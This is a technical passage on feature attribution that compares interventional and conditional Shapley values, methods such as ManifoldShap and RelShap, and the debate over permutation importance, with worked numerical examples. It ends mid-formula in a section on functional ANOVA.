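Average interventional attributions can't always be read as contributions to accuracy, because some may be negative even when the feature is informative. Frye and colleagues trained a network to classify abalone, a type of sea snail, as older or younger than the median from eight physical characteristics, including closely correlated weights and lengths. One characteristic had a large negative average attribution under the interventional function, but all the averages were positive under the conditional one.

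They explain this with a medical example. Sicker patients get more intensive treatment, which slightly reduces the risk of death for a given severity of illness. Intensively treated patients still die more often than others, so knowing about the treatment alone helps to predict death. Under the interventional function, treatment lowers these patients' predicted risk, which on average moves predictions away from the actual outcomes. The resulting negative number is misleading as a measure of predictive value, but a doctor may well want to know that the model associates more treatment with lower risk.

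### The best guess from partial knowledge

Aas and colleagues reach the conditional function without assuming a perfect model. They want $v(S)$ to be close to the model's prediction $f(x)$ when we know only $x_S$. If we guess the number $g$, our average squared error among people with those known values is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X) - g)^2 \mid x_S\right] = \operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid x_S) + \left(g - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]\right)^2.$$

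The first term is the same for every guess, and the second is zero only when $g$ is the conditional expectation.

In the earlier linear model, $2x_1 + 3x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, the predictions for people with $x_1 = 1$ average 4.4 and have a standard deviation of 1.8. Estimating these predictions with the conditional function's value, 4.4, gives an average squared error of 3.24, while the interventional function's value, 2, gives an error of 9. Squared error is a choice, and Aas and colleagues note that one could use the conditional median instead of the mean.

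Frye and colleagues use the same error to compare two ways of estimating the conditional function. One is to train a generative neural network to fill in plausible values for the absent features. The other is to train a network to predict the original model's output directly from the known features. The table gives the errors of both on test data, along with the error of the interventional function.

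| Data | Interventional | Generative network | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

No method can reach zero error, because the known features don't fully determine the prediction. For the drug data, exact matching gives an error of 0.0436, so direct prediction came very close to the optimum. It also needed only about a tenth as many evaluations of the original model as the generative method. However, it must be retrained for each new model, whereas one generative network works for every model that uses the same data.

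### Simulations and a mortgage model

The three-feature simulations by Aas and colleagues showed that the best estimator depends on the shape of the data. They also simulated ten features with skewed distributions and many extreme values, to resemble real banking data. The outcome was a sum of step functions of nine of the features, and the model was a set of boosted decision trees. They measured the average absolute difference between each method's attributions and the true conditional ones.

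| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| original Kernel SHAP (assumes independence) | 1.182 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| similar records | 0.307 |
| similar records for up to three known features, Gaussian otherwise | 0.199 |

The combined method did best because the two approaches have different weaknesses. Giving more weight to similar records works well when few features are known, but when many are known, hardly any records are similar. The Gaussian method avoids this problem, but its assumptions about how the data are distributed may be wrong.

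The choice of target favours the conditional side here, just as it favoured the other side in the experiments by Janzing and colleagues. The choice of estimator also matters for anyone who wants conditional attributions, since the Gaussian method's error was nearly twice that of the combined method.

Aas and colleagues then applied the combined method to a model that predicts mortgage default. Its 28 features summarised a year of daily bank records, such as the average balance of a savings account or the largest balance of a current account. They trained the model, a set of boosted trees, on 12,696 customers and tested it on 1,921. It gave a random defaulter in the test set a higher risk than a random non-defaulter 88 per cent of the time.

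The conditional and Kernel SHAP attributions were similar for two features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different for two others that were strongly related to many features, including the largest current-account balance. The researchers also added up the attributions within 12 groups of related features. For one customer, group 12 raised the predicted risk most according to the conditional method, but lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP.

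Such reversals can happen even in a linear model. With $f = -x_1 + 3x_2$, a correlation of 0.8 and an input of $(1, 1)$, feature 1 has an interventional attribution of −1 and a conditional attribution of 0.6. A high value of $x_1$ lowers the score directly, but it tends to occur with a high value of $x_2$, which raises the score by more.

Aas and colleagues trust the conditional explanation of the mortgage model because their method did better in the simulations, but those simulations tested only how accurately the method estimates conditional attributions.

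### Dependence on the population

A conditional attribution describes the model and the data together, so it can change when only the data change. Suppose the program still returns $x_1$, but the second coin is now tossed independently instead of copying the first. The second coin's conditional attribution falls from 1/4 to zero, while the interventional attributions stay the same. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, agree that an explanation's dependence on unrealistic inputs is a problem, but object that conditional attributions are too sensitive to the feature distribution.

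They propose keeping the interventional calculation and discarding inputs outside the region where data occur. This reduces the problem but does not always remove it. In the copied-coin example, only the matching pairs would remain, so an unused copy would still get 1/4.

The distribution also has to be estimated. Yeh and colleagues point out that the direct-prediction method has a weakness, because a network flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly would reproduce the exact-match estimate, which gives every feature an equal share when each person's values are unique. Limiting the network's flexibility can prevent this, and Frye and colleagues report low test errors, which suggest that their networks had learned more general patterns. But a low error doesn't guarantee a correct attribution. Yeh and colleagues altered such a network so that the attribution for sex fell by more than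 half, while its validation error barely changed, from 0.0278 to 0.0277.

Gnasso bounds the bias caused by a wrong model of the dependence between features. For a measure of a feature's importance across the whole population, the bias is at most proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the chosen family of distributions can't represent the true dependence, more data won't remove this bias, and the confidence interval will narrow around the wrong value.

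Conditional attributions can also be less stable when the input changes slightly. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.99, raising one by 0.3 moves the expected value of the other by about two of its conditional standard deviations. The conditional function then averages over mostly different values of the absent feature. Lin and colleagues therefore get a weaker stability guarantee for conditional attributions than for interventional ones, though these worst-case bounds are often far from what happens in practice.

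### Information or code

The equivalence argument has a drawback for anyone who wants to know how a program works. If all programs that agree on the data get the same conditional attributions, these attributions can't show which inputs a program reads. This matters when the correlation between inputs breaks down. If the first coin shows 1 and a fault makes the second show 0, the program $x_1$ returns 1, $x_2$ returns 0 and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ returns 10. An engineer would want to know this before the fault occurs.

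Frye and colleagues reply that the information a feature contains is what matters, since a developer can rewrite a model's formula without changing its decisions. Their second census network no longer responded to the sex field, but its decisions stayed the same for almost everyone. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that conditional attributions could help detect a model that depends on an excluded sensitive feature through correlated features. They add that a simple correlation analysis can also identify these substitutes.

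The reply is convincing if the concern is how decisions differ between groups, but a conditional attribution for sex doesn't show how the difference arises. If men work longer hours on average, sex will get credit even when the model uses only working hours. The attribution may look the same as it would for a model that reads the sex field or reconstructs it from other inputs. *Explaining by Removing*, which makes the strongest case for conditional averaging, accepts that interventional methods may be preferable for understanding how a model calculates its predictions.

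Frye and colleagues doubt that interventional attributions are reliable even for that purpose, because these attributions depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any it was trained on. In a simulated outlier-detection task where the researchers knew which features made a case unusual, the interventional function often gave the highest attributions to the wrong features.

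## Evaluating a model on inputs that cannot occur

The interventional function combines a person's known values with the rest of another record. Suppose a lender's model uses age and years in work, and a 20-year-old applicant has worked for one year. If only age is known and the other record belongs to a 52-year-old who has worked for 30 years, the software runs the model on a 20-year-old with 30 years in work. No such person exists, but the output counts as much as any other in the average. Frye and colleagues call such combinations splices.

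For some models, nearly every input spliced from two records is impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* considers a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two. If we keep the first two from one record and copy the third from another, the third will almost never equal their product.

*RelShap* measured how often splicing breaks exact rules in nine datasets, such as a rule that each age belongs to one life stage. The share of coalitions affected ranged from about 5 per cent to more than 94 per cent across the datasets, and was about 20 per cent in a widely used set of German credit records. Drawing each absent feature separately breaks more rules, because the absent features can then also conflict with one another. The analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* still rated explanations of this kind the clearest,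 so a clear explanation may rest on unrealistic inputs.

### Why training leaves these outputs open

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training records. If no record combines an age of 20 with 30 years in work, the model can return anything for that input without changing its training error. The output depends on the type of model. A linear model extends its trend, while a decision tree that splits only on age returns the same output as for any other 20-year-old. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation.

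A simplified population shows how much this can matter. Half the applicants are young with a short work history, and the model gives them a 0.3 chance of default. The other half are older with a long history, and their predicted chance is 0.1. Let $a$ be the model's output for someone young with a long history and $b$ its output for someone older with a short one. For a young applicant, the interventional attributions are

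$$\phi_{\text{age}} = 0.05 + \frac{a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_{\text{work}} = 0.05 - \frac{a-b}{4}.$$

The real applicants determine only the total, 0.10. If $a = b$, the two features share it equally. If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, age gets all of it. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, age gets 0.30 and work history gets −0.20. As with the copied coin, the conditional attributions are the same in every case, 0.05 each. A model's behaviour on impossible inputs can therefore make an interventional explanation of a biased model misleading.

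Frye and colleagues saw a related effect in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Splicing combines pixels from one digit with pixels from others, and the network made sensible predictions only when most pixels came from the original. The interventional attributions therefore depended mainly on very large coalitions, while the conditional value function needed far fewer known pixels.

### Explaining known outliers

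To test outlier detection, the same researchers simulated 10,000 records with 20 features each. Every record had a hidden value of 0 or 1, and in 99 per cent of the records all the features were noisy readings of that value. The other 1 per cent were outliers, whose first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which detects outliers by how easily random splits separate them from other records, classified every record correctly at every noise level.

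Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features received the five highest attributions. About a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Errors were far rarer with the conditional function.

Splicing causes the interventional errors by creating new outliers. Suppose an outlier's first five features are close to 1 and its other fifteen are close to 0, and we know only features 6 to 10. About half of the background records have a hidden value of 1, so splicing often produces a record with five zeros and fifteen ones, which the forest flags as an outlier. Features 6 to 10 then get credit for a conflict that was not in the original record. The conditional function would almost always fill in the other features with values close to 0 and produce a normal record. In one example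 from the paper, feature 7 received a higher attribution than three of the five responsible features.

This is good evidence that splicing can mislead someone investigating an unusual record, but two features of the test helped the conditional function. First, Frye and colleagues drew absent values from the true distributions, so the conditional attributions had none of the modelling error they would have on real data. Second, the correct answer comes from how the researchers generated the data. The forest detects a mismatch between two groups of features, and reversing either the first five readings or the fifteen ordinary ones would remove it. Attributing the mismatch to the five is still more useful because it involves fewer changes.

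Their abalone result, in which one physical characteristic had a large negative average attribution, is weaker evidence against impossible inputs. The close correlations in those data make many splices unrealistic, but a negative average can also occur when a model is right about every combination. In the earlier example of illness and treatment, suppose 40 per cent of patients are mildly ill and untreated, 40 per cent are severely ill and treated, and the other two combinations make up 10 per cent each. Without treatment, the risk of death is 20 per cent for mild illness and 90 per cent for severe illness, and treatment lowers either risk by 10 percentage points.

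If a model predicts these risks exactly, treatment's average contribution to the probability the model gives to the actual outcome is −0.016 under the interventional function and 0.027 under the conditional one. With nothing known beforehand, combining the two features independently would give each unusual combination a share of 25 per cent instead of 10. All four kinds of patient exist in this example, so the negative value comes from this weighting and not from extrapolation. Frye and colleagues likewise attribute the negative value in their own two-feature simulation to excessive weight on uncommon splices.

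### When odd inputs matter

A supporter of the interventional function can reply that a program's response to an odd input is still a fact about the program. Such inputs may also reach a real system. For instance, if a clerk enters months instead of years, the mistake could raise an applicant's predicted risk from 0.3 to 1. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues acknowledge the objection about impossible data points but still consider being true to the model the best choice for most explanations.

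Real people can have rare combinations of features too. Janzing and colleagues say that explaining why an output is far from the average is particularly interesting for understanding outliers. A method that discards rare combinations may be least reliable for these cases.

The reply shows that these outputs are worth knowing, but an attribution is a poor way to report them. In the lending example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, age's attribution of 0.30 consists of 0.05 that the real applicants would support and 0.25 that comes from impossible ones, and the reader sees only the sum. A developer would learn more by running the program on the two impossible inputs. The weight that splicing gives to these inputs is also unrelated to how often a data-entry error would produce them.

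Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding impossible inputs by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. A lender could replace years worked with the proportion of adult life spent working, since any proportion is possible at any age. The attributions would then refer to the new feature instead of the one on the application form. Independent factors may also be hard to find when there are many features.

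### Discarding implausible splices

The conditional function avoids impossible inputs if its estimate of the distribution is right, but it gives credit to features the model does not use. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* also objects that conditioning works backwards from effects to causes, because learning an effect's value changes the distribution of its cause. Several researchers have therefore looked for a compromise.

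ManifoldShap, the method of Taufiq and colleagues, averages the output only over splices inside a chosen region $Z$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid (x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \in Z\right].$$

If only 20 of 100 background records give a 20-year-old a plausible work history, $v(\{\text{age}\})$ is the model's average output over the inputs that combine the age with each of those 20 records. The region of plausible inputs can contain all inputs whose density in the data exceeds a threshold, or it can be the smallest region that holds, say, 99 per cent of the data. A classifier trained to distinguish real records from altered ones can also identify plausible inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that such methods need an additional model, which someone has to validate.

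Changing the model outside $Z$ does not affect the attributions. Changing its outputs inside $Z$ by at most $\delta$ changes each $v(S)$ by at most $\delta$. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among methods that average the output over some distribution and are robust in this way, theirs uses a distribution as close as possible to the interventional one.

As with the copied coin, an unused feature can still receive credit. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero credit if $Z$ limits each feature separately, for example to ages from 18 to 70 and work histories from 0 to 50 years. But that region still includes an age of 20 with 30 years in work. If $Z$ excludes that combination, knowing the age changes which work histories remain possible, so age can get credit even if the model uses only years in work. Taufiq and colleagues defend this result by imagining a second program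 that matches the first inside $Z$ and returns zero outside it. The second program depends on age, and nobody could distinguish it from the first by their outputs inside $Z$.

ManifoldShap also changes the total that the attributions add up to, which becomes the difference between the prediction and the average prediction inside $Z$. It cannot explain predictions for people outside $Z$. A larger $Z$ includes more unusual people and brings the attributions closer to the interventional ones, but it also makes them depend more on the model's extrapolation.

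Taufiq and colleagues tested this trade-off on a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where the two features have a correlation of 0.85. They then added $5x_2$ to the output outside a region estimated to contain 99.9 per cent of the data, and the test error remained zero. The table shows how often, among 500 inputs, $x_2$ received the larger attribution in absolute value.

| Value function | Original model | Altered model |
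|---|---|---|
| interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| conditional | more than 30% | more than 10% |

The researchers took the original model's interventional attributions as correct for both models. That is reasonable if behaviour outside the region is irrelevant. But the altered model uses $x_2$ there, so its interventional attributions are accurate for someone who wants to explain the whole function.

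### Weighting outputs by density

Yeh and colleagues keep every splice but multiply the model's output by the density $p$ of the input in the data. With a single baseline $x'$, their value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})\,p(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}}).$$

They prove that no other value function satisfies all their conditions, which concern the model and the density together. One condition limits the effect of changing the model where data are rare. If the change in output multiplied by the density never exceeds $\epsilon$, $v(S)$ can change by at most a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$. The conditional function fails this condition because it divides by the density of the known features, which can be very small.

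In the lending example, let the baseline be an older applicant with a long work history. Each real combination has probability 0.5, so $v$ is 0.05 when nothing is known and 0.15 when both features are known. When only one feature is known, $v$ is zero because the splice is impossible. The outputs $a$ and $b$ no longer affect the result, but the method counts these splices as zeros, whereas ManifoldShap would leave them out. Age and work history get 0.05 each, for a total of 0.10, although the two applicants' predictions differ by 0.20.

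The method's attributions therefore explain $f(x)p(x)$ instead of the prediction, and they no longer add up to the usual total. A feature is guaranteed to get zero only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. Taufiq and colleagues show how misleading this can be with the model $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$ and two independent standard Gaussian features. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone, so $x_1$ gets zero for every input even though it is the only feature the model uses. The density also depends on how a lender records a feature, so replacing income with its logarithm can change the attributions even if every prediction stays the same.

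An experiment with photographs supports this reading. Yeh and colleagues removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how quickly the output fell. The density-weighted ranking reduced $f(x)p(x)$ fastest, but the Baseline Shapley ranking reduced the prediction $f(x)$ fastest. Training the density classifier for the weighted method took 74 seconds, compared with about 50 minutes for the conditional method's direct-prediction network.

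### Using rules about the data

Some impossible inputs break a rule that the database contains. *RelShap* considers a loan model that uses both age and life stage, where each age belongs to exactly one life stage. For a rejected 35-year-old, Kernel SHAP gave life stage the highest attribution, 0.23, partly because it combined an age of 35 with the life stage "older". RelShap sets life stage to the matching value whenever age is known, and with this change life stage received zero and age ranked first. The method finds such rules in the structure of the database, in the query that produced the table, or in the data.

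*RelShap* also tests a model whose output depends only on age for valid records but has an extra term for impossible combinations of age and life stage. Kernel SHAP produced impossible combinations in 31.8 per cent of coalitions, compared with 5.1 per cent for ManifoldShap, 4.8 per cent for an estimated conditional method and none for RelShap. Only RelShap always gave age the larger attribution, however strong the extra term was. The test favours RelShap because it had the exact rule for valid combinations, while the other methods had to estimate what was plausible. A conditional value function that used the true distribution would also have produced no impossible combinations.

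RelShap also loses the guarantee that unused features get zero credit, because half of life stage's credit can move to age, as in the earlier linear model. The rule works in only one direction, so if only life stage is known, a randomly drawn age may still conflict with it. Preventing this requires a second rule that lists the ages allowed at each life stage. RelShap can derive this second rule from the data when the determined feature has no more than 20 values.

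The results depend on the rules being correct. In a small dataset, a rule may hold by chance, and the automatic search misses relationships with even a few exceptions. Age does not determine years in work, so a search for features that determine one another would not rule out a 20-year-old with 30 years in work. The lender would have to add a rule that limits years in work by age.

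## The earlier dispute over permutation feature importance

Before SHAP, statisticians disagreed about whether to break or preserve correlations when replacing a feature's values to compute permutation importance. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in his 2001 paper on random forests. It measures how much a model's accuracy over a whole dataset depends on each feature, so it doesn't explain individual predictions.

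To score income in a credit model, a lender first measures the model's error on a set of past applicants. It then shuffles the income column, so that each applicant gets someone else's income, and measures the error again without retraining the model. The score is the rise in error:

$$\text{importance}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X'_j, X_{-j}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X))\right].$$

Here $Y$ is the actual outcome, $L$ measures the error, $X'_j$ is the replacement value and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the records, and Breiman measured the error on the records left out of that sample.

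### Shuffling within groups of similar cases

Shuffling a column breaks its link with the outcome and its links with the other columns. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) argued in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* that a high score is therefore ambiguous, since either break can raise the error. In their example, hospitals with more surgical complications have higher death rates because hospitals that treat more serious cases have more of both. The association disappears among equally ill patients, so the complication rate adds little to a prediction of deaths once we know how ill the patients are, but ordinary shuffling can still give it a high score.

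Strobl and colleagues proposed shuffling a feature only among records with similar values of the features correlated with it. For each tree, they divide the records into cells at the tree's cutpoints for those correlated features. If a tree splits age at 30 and 50, for instance, they shuffle incomes only among applicants in the same age band.

They tested this on simulated data with twelve features and a linear outcome. The first four features had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and the rest were independent. The correlated features had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0, the next four had −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. Each correlated feature therefore had an uncorrelated counterpart with a coefficient of the same size.

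Over 500 runs, ordinary shuffling gave the correlated features much higher scores than their counterparts. Shuffling within cells gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ almost the same scores as $x_5$ and $x_6$. It lowered the scores of $x_3$ and $x_4$, but these stayed above those of $x_7$ and $x_8$. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, also found that ordinary shuffling overstates the importance of correlated features.

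Some of the bias comes from how trees are built. A tree chooses one split at a time, so $x_4$ looks useful until the tree has split on the features correlated with $x_4$. The finished forest therefore uses $x_4$, and no method of shuffling can change that.

The researchers also applied both methods to 310 amino acid sequences, using 104 features to predict whether a sequence binds to a target. When they shuffled within cells, polarity at the third position rose from 11th to 7th place and overtook two features that were correlated with more influential ones. The correct ranking is unknown, so this example shows only that the choice of method matters in practice.

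### The formulas for a linear model

Suppose a linear model has coefficient $b_j$ for feature $j$, and we measure squared error. Let $e = Y - f(X)$ be the model's original error, or residual. Replacing $X_j$ with $X'_j$ changes the error to

$$e + b_j(X_j - X'_j).$$

If the residuals are unrelated to the features, the cross term averages to zero when we square this, and the score is $b_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[(X_j - X'_j)^2]$. Under ordinary shuffling, $X_j$ and $X'_j$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so the average squared difference is twice the variance:

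$$\text{marginal importance}_j = 2b_j^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j).$$

For conditional importance, the replacement comes from the distribution of $X_j$ given the other features. Only the variation that the other features can't predict remains:

$$\text{conditional importance}_j = 2b_j^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j)(1 - R_j^2),$$

where $R_j^2$ is the proportion of the variance of feature $j$ that the other features explain. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give both results for a linear model fitted by least squares.

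When two features have a correlation of 0.9, $R_j^2$ is 0.81 and the factor is 0.19. For the model $2x_1 + 3x_2$ with standardised features, the marginal scores are 8 and 18 and the conditional scores are 1.52 and 3.42. If either coefficient is zero, both of that feature's scores are zero, whatever the correlation.

The formulas give some reason to doubt Strobl and colleagues' interpretation of their simulation. A model with the true coefficients would give $x_1$ and $x_5$ the same marginal score, 50, so correlation alone does not inflate the marginal score. But the other three correlated features explain about 87 per cent of the variance of $x_1$, so its exact conditional score would be only 6.6, while that of $x_5$ would still be 50. Strobl and colleagues took the nearly equal scores they obtained as a sign that the method reflected the true coefficients. More likely, the forest relied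 too heavily on correlated features, and shuffling within cells reduced their scores enough to roughly offset this.

### Extrapolation in flexible models

If correlation does not inflate the scores of a linear model, something else must explain the high scores in random forests. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2021), the expanded journal version of their 2019 paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou attribute them to extrapolation. For example, if a model uses sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the score then depends on whatever the model happens to predict for them.

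Their main simulation had ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

The researchers generated 2,000 records at a time, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on them, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. When all the features were independent, they ranked in the same order for all three models. When only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, with a correlation of 0.9, those two ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ for the forest and the network, although all five have the same coefficients. They also often ranked above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient. The ranking for the linear model was still correct.

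In a variant where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had coefficients of 0.8, the bias disappeared in large samples if the correlation was weak, but if it was strong, the bias shrank and still remained at 5,000 records.

A smaller simulation shows how the bias arises in a forest. The outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ had no effect but was strongly correlated with $x_1$. The records therefore lay close to a diagonal line, with none in the corners where one feature is low and the other is high. Where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high, a tree predicts the average outcome of training records from one end of the diagonal or the other. If those records have high values of both features, the prediction is far too high. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many records into the empty corners, which changes their predictions and makes $x_2$ look important. In neural networks the problem was instability, as the predictions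 of networks trained on different samples differed more at points further from the data.

Hooker and colleagues distinguish this bias from the choice of what to measure. Someone auditing a fixed model may want to know how it responds to a shuffled column, including on strange inputs. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the relationship that generated the data, and for that they recommend conditional replacement, retraining the model, or ideally both.

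The simplest retraining method is to drop the feature, refit the model and measure how much the error rises. In the linear case, this gives $b_j^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j)(1 - R_j^2)$ if the other features predict feature $j$ linearly. That is half the conditional permutation score, because a randomly drawn replacement adds variation of its own, but both scores rank the features in the same order. The paper's subtitle, "There Is No Free Variable Importance", refers to the fact that each of these alternatives needs either a retrained model or a model of how the features depend on one another.

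The choice also affected results on a real dataset of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under the forest's standard permutation measure but quite low when the researchers shuffled it and then retrained the forest. They warn that an analyst who used the standard measure to select features might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

Retraining after an ordinary shuffle can still mislead. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues added features that were correlated with the real ones but contained no further information about the outcome. A significance test should have found these useful in about 5 per cent of trials. The rate was often well above that when the comparison model was trained on shuffled copies, but close to 5 per cent when the replacements were drawn from the correct conditional distribution.

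### Better replacements and clearer questions

In 2019, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed an alternative to shuffling within cells for drawing conditional replacements. They predict the feature from all the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the records and add them back to the predictions. An applicant's replacement income is then the income predicted from their other features, plus someone else's prediction error. They also studied how much a feature's importance varies among models that predict almost equally well, since a score for one model may not hold for another.

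Shuffling the errors can still produce impossible values. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by converting each feature to a normal distribution according to its ranks, shuffling the errors, and converting back. Every replacement then lies within the feature's observed range. They prove that the new records follow the original distribution if the converted features are jointly normal.

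They repeated the ten-feature simulation and calculated the exact scores for the true model. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered the conditional score of $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0.1667 to 0.0332, close to what the linear formula predicts. Their method gave results close to these values for the linear model and the neural network, but more variable results for the forest. Ordinary shuffling inflated the two scores only in the forest, whereas Hooker and colleagues had also found inflation in neural networks.

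The fall to 0.0332 comes from measuring a different quantity, not from correcting for extrapolation, since the true model makes no errors anywhere. Extrapolation is a more plausible explanation for their results on Boston house prices. They fitted a linear regression with interaction terms, and ordinary shuffling gave a score of about 220 to the share of land zoned for large lots, although the variance of the prices was 84. With their conditional method, the score fell to 0.72. SHAP values for the same regression included an attribution of 448 to the tax rate for a home with a predicted price of 6. The random forest was much less affected.

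Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, show how a feature unrelated to the outcome can get a high marginal score. In their simulation, $x_2$ was a nearly exact copy of $x_1$ and neither was related to the outcome, but the fitted linear model still included $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. These two terms nearly cancel in the original data, but shuffling either feature stops them from cancelling, so both features appeared important.

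The guide recommends choosing a measure to suit the question being asked. A doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with a disease at all, whether it adds information beyond all the other biomarkers, or whether a particular cheaper set of tests could replace it. Sampling error aside, a nonzero conditional score means that the feature adds information beyond all the others. A score of zero is less informative, because the model may have failed to use a relevant feature.

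The R package *xplainfi* (2026) also supports intermediate choices through relative feature importance, in which the user chooses the features to condition on. Choosing none gives marginal importance, and choosing all the others gives conditional importance. Even so, *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites work by Dries Debeer and Carolin Strobl, among others, as evidence that dependence between features can make permutation scores hard to interpret.

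### Two meanings of "conditional"

Conditional permutation importance always gives a score of zero to a feature the model does not use, whereas conditional Shapley values can give that feature credit. Both methods draw replacement values from a conditional distribution, but they replace different features.

Suppose a model uses income but ignores education, which is correlated with income. Conditional permutation replaces an applicant's education but not their income, so the prediction stays the same. Conditional Shapley values are also computed from coalitions in which education is known but income is not. In those coalitions, education receives credit because it provides information about income.

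Conditional permutation therefore measures what a feature adds once all the others are known. Shapley's formula averages that contribution with what the feature adds to every smaller coalition.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example in which three features form a chain. Feature $x_1$ has variance 1, $x_2$ is $x_1$ plus independent noise of variance 1, $x_3$ is $x_2$ plus another independent noise term of variance 1, and the outcome is $x_3$ plus noise. The best model is $f(x) = x_3$, which does not use $x_1$ or $x_2$. The last column of the table gives each feature's Shapley value for explained variance, and the permutation scores follow from the linear formulas.

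| Feature | Marginal permutation | Conditional permutation | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| $x_3$ | 6 | 2 | 11/6 |

When $x_1$ is added first, it explains a variance of 1, because it helps to predict $x_3$, but it adds nothing after either of the other features. It comes first in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Conditional permutation measures only what $x_1$ adds when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are already known, which is zero.

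Ewald and colleagues found the same difference in their simulation. The outcome depended on $x_4$, a noisy copy of $x_3$, so $x_3$ did not help predict the outcome once $x_4$ was known. Conditional permutation gave $x_3$ almost no importance, but conditional Shapley values for the model's accuracy did give it importance.

Conditional permutation can also give zero importance to a feature the model uses. In the copied-coin example, the second coin determines the first, so resampling the first coin given the second always returns its actual value. Both coins therefore score zero, even though the model's output is the first coin. Conditional Shapley values divide the credit equally between the coins, and marginal permutation gives it all to the first.

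To select features, Zheng and Raskutti replace Shapley's average with the smallest contribution a feature makes in any order of adding the features. This gives zero to $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the chain. The method assumes that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. That assumption fails if the outcome is 1 exactly when two independent fair coins differ. Neither coin is informative alone, so the smallest contribution is zero for both, although together they determine the outcome.

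## Functional ANOVA as a common account of the disagreement

Conditional permutation importance and conditional Shapley values draw replacements from the same kind of distribution, yet they can score the same feature differently. Explanation methods therefore differ both in how they fill in absent features and in how they combine the results. Functional ANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance, keeps these two choices apart. It writes a function as a sum of a constant, single-feature effects and interactions:

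$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_N(x).$$

The idea goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work on independent variables. The sum is not unique without a further rule, such as the one a value function supplies, because adding 7 to one term and subtracting it from another leaves the function unchanged.

### From a value function to effects and interactions

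With two features, the constant is $v(\emptyset)$ and the effect of feature 1 is $v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$. The interaction is whatever the two single effects leave unexplained:

$$f_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

For larger sets, the same principle of inclusion and exclusion gives

$$f_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) reserves the name "functional ANOVA" for terms calculated from a distribution in which the features are independent. Only those terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the prediction. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for terms calculated from any of the usual value functions.

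Shapley values follow from these terms. The value of a coalition is the sum of all the terms whose features are in it. As features arrive one at a time, an interaction among three features therefore enters the total only when the last of the three arrives. Each of them is last in a third of the orders, so each receives a third of the interaction. In general,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S}{|S|},$$

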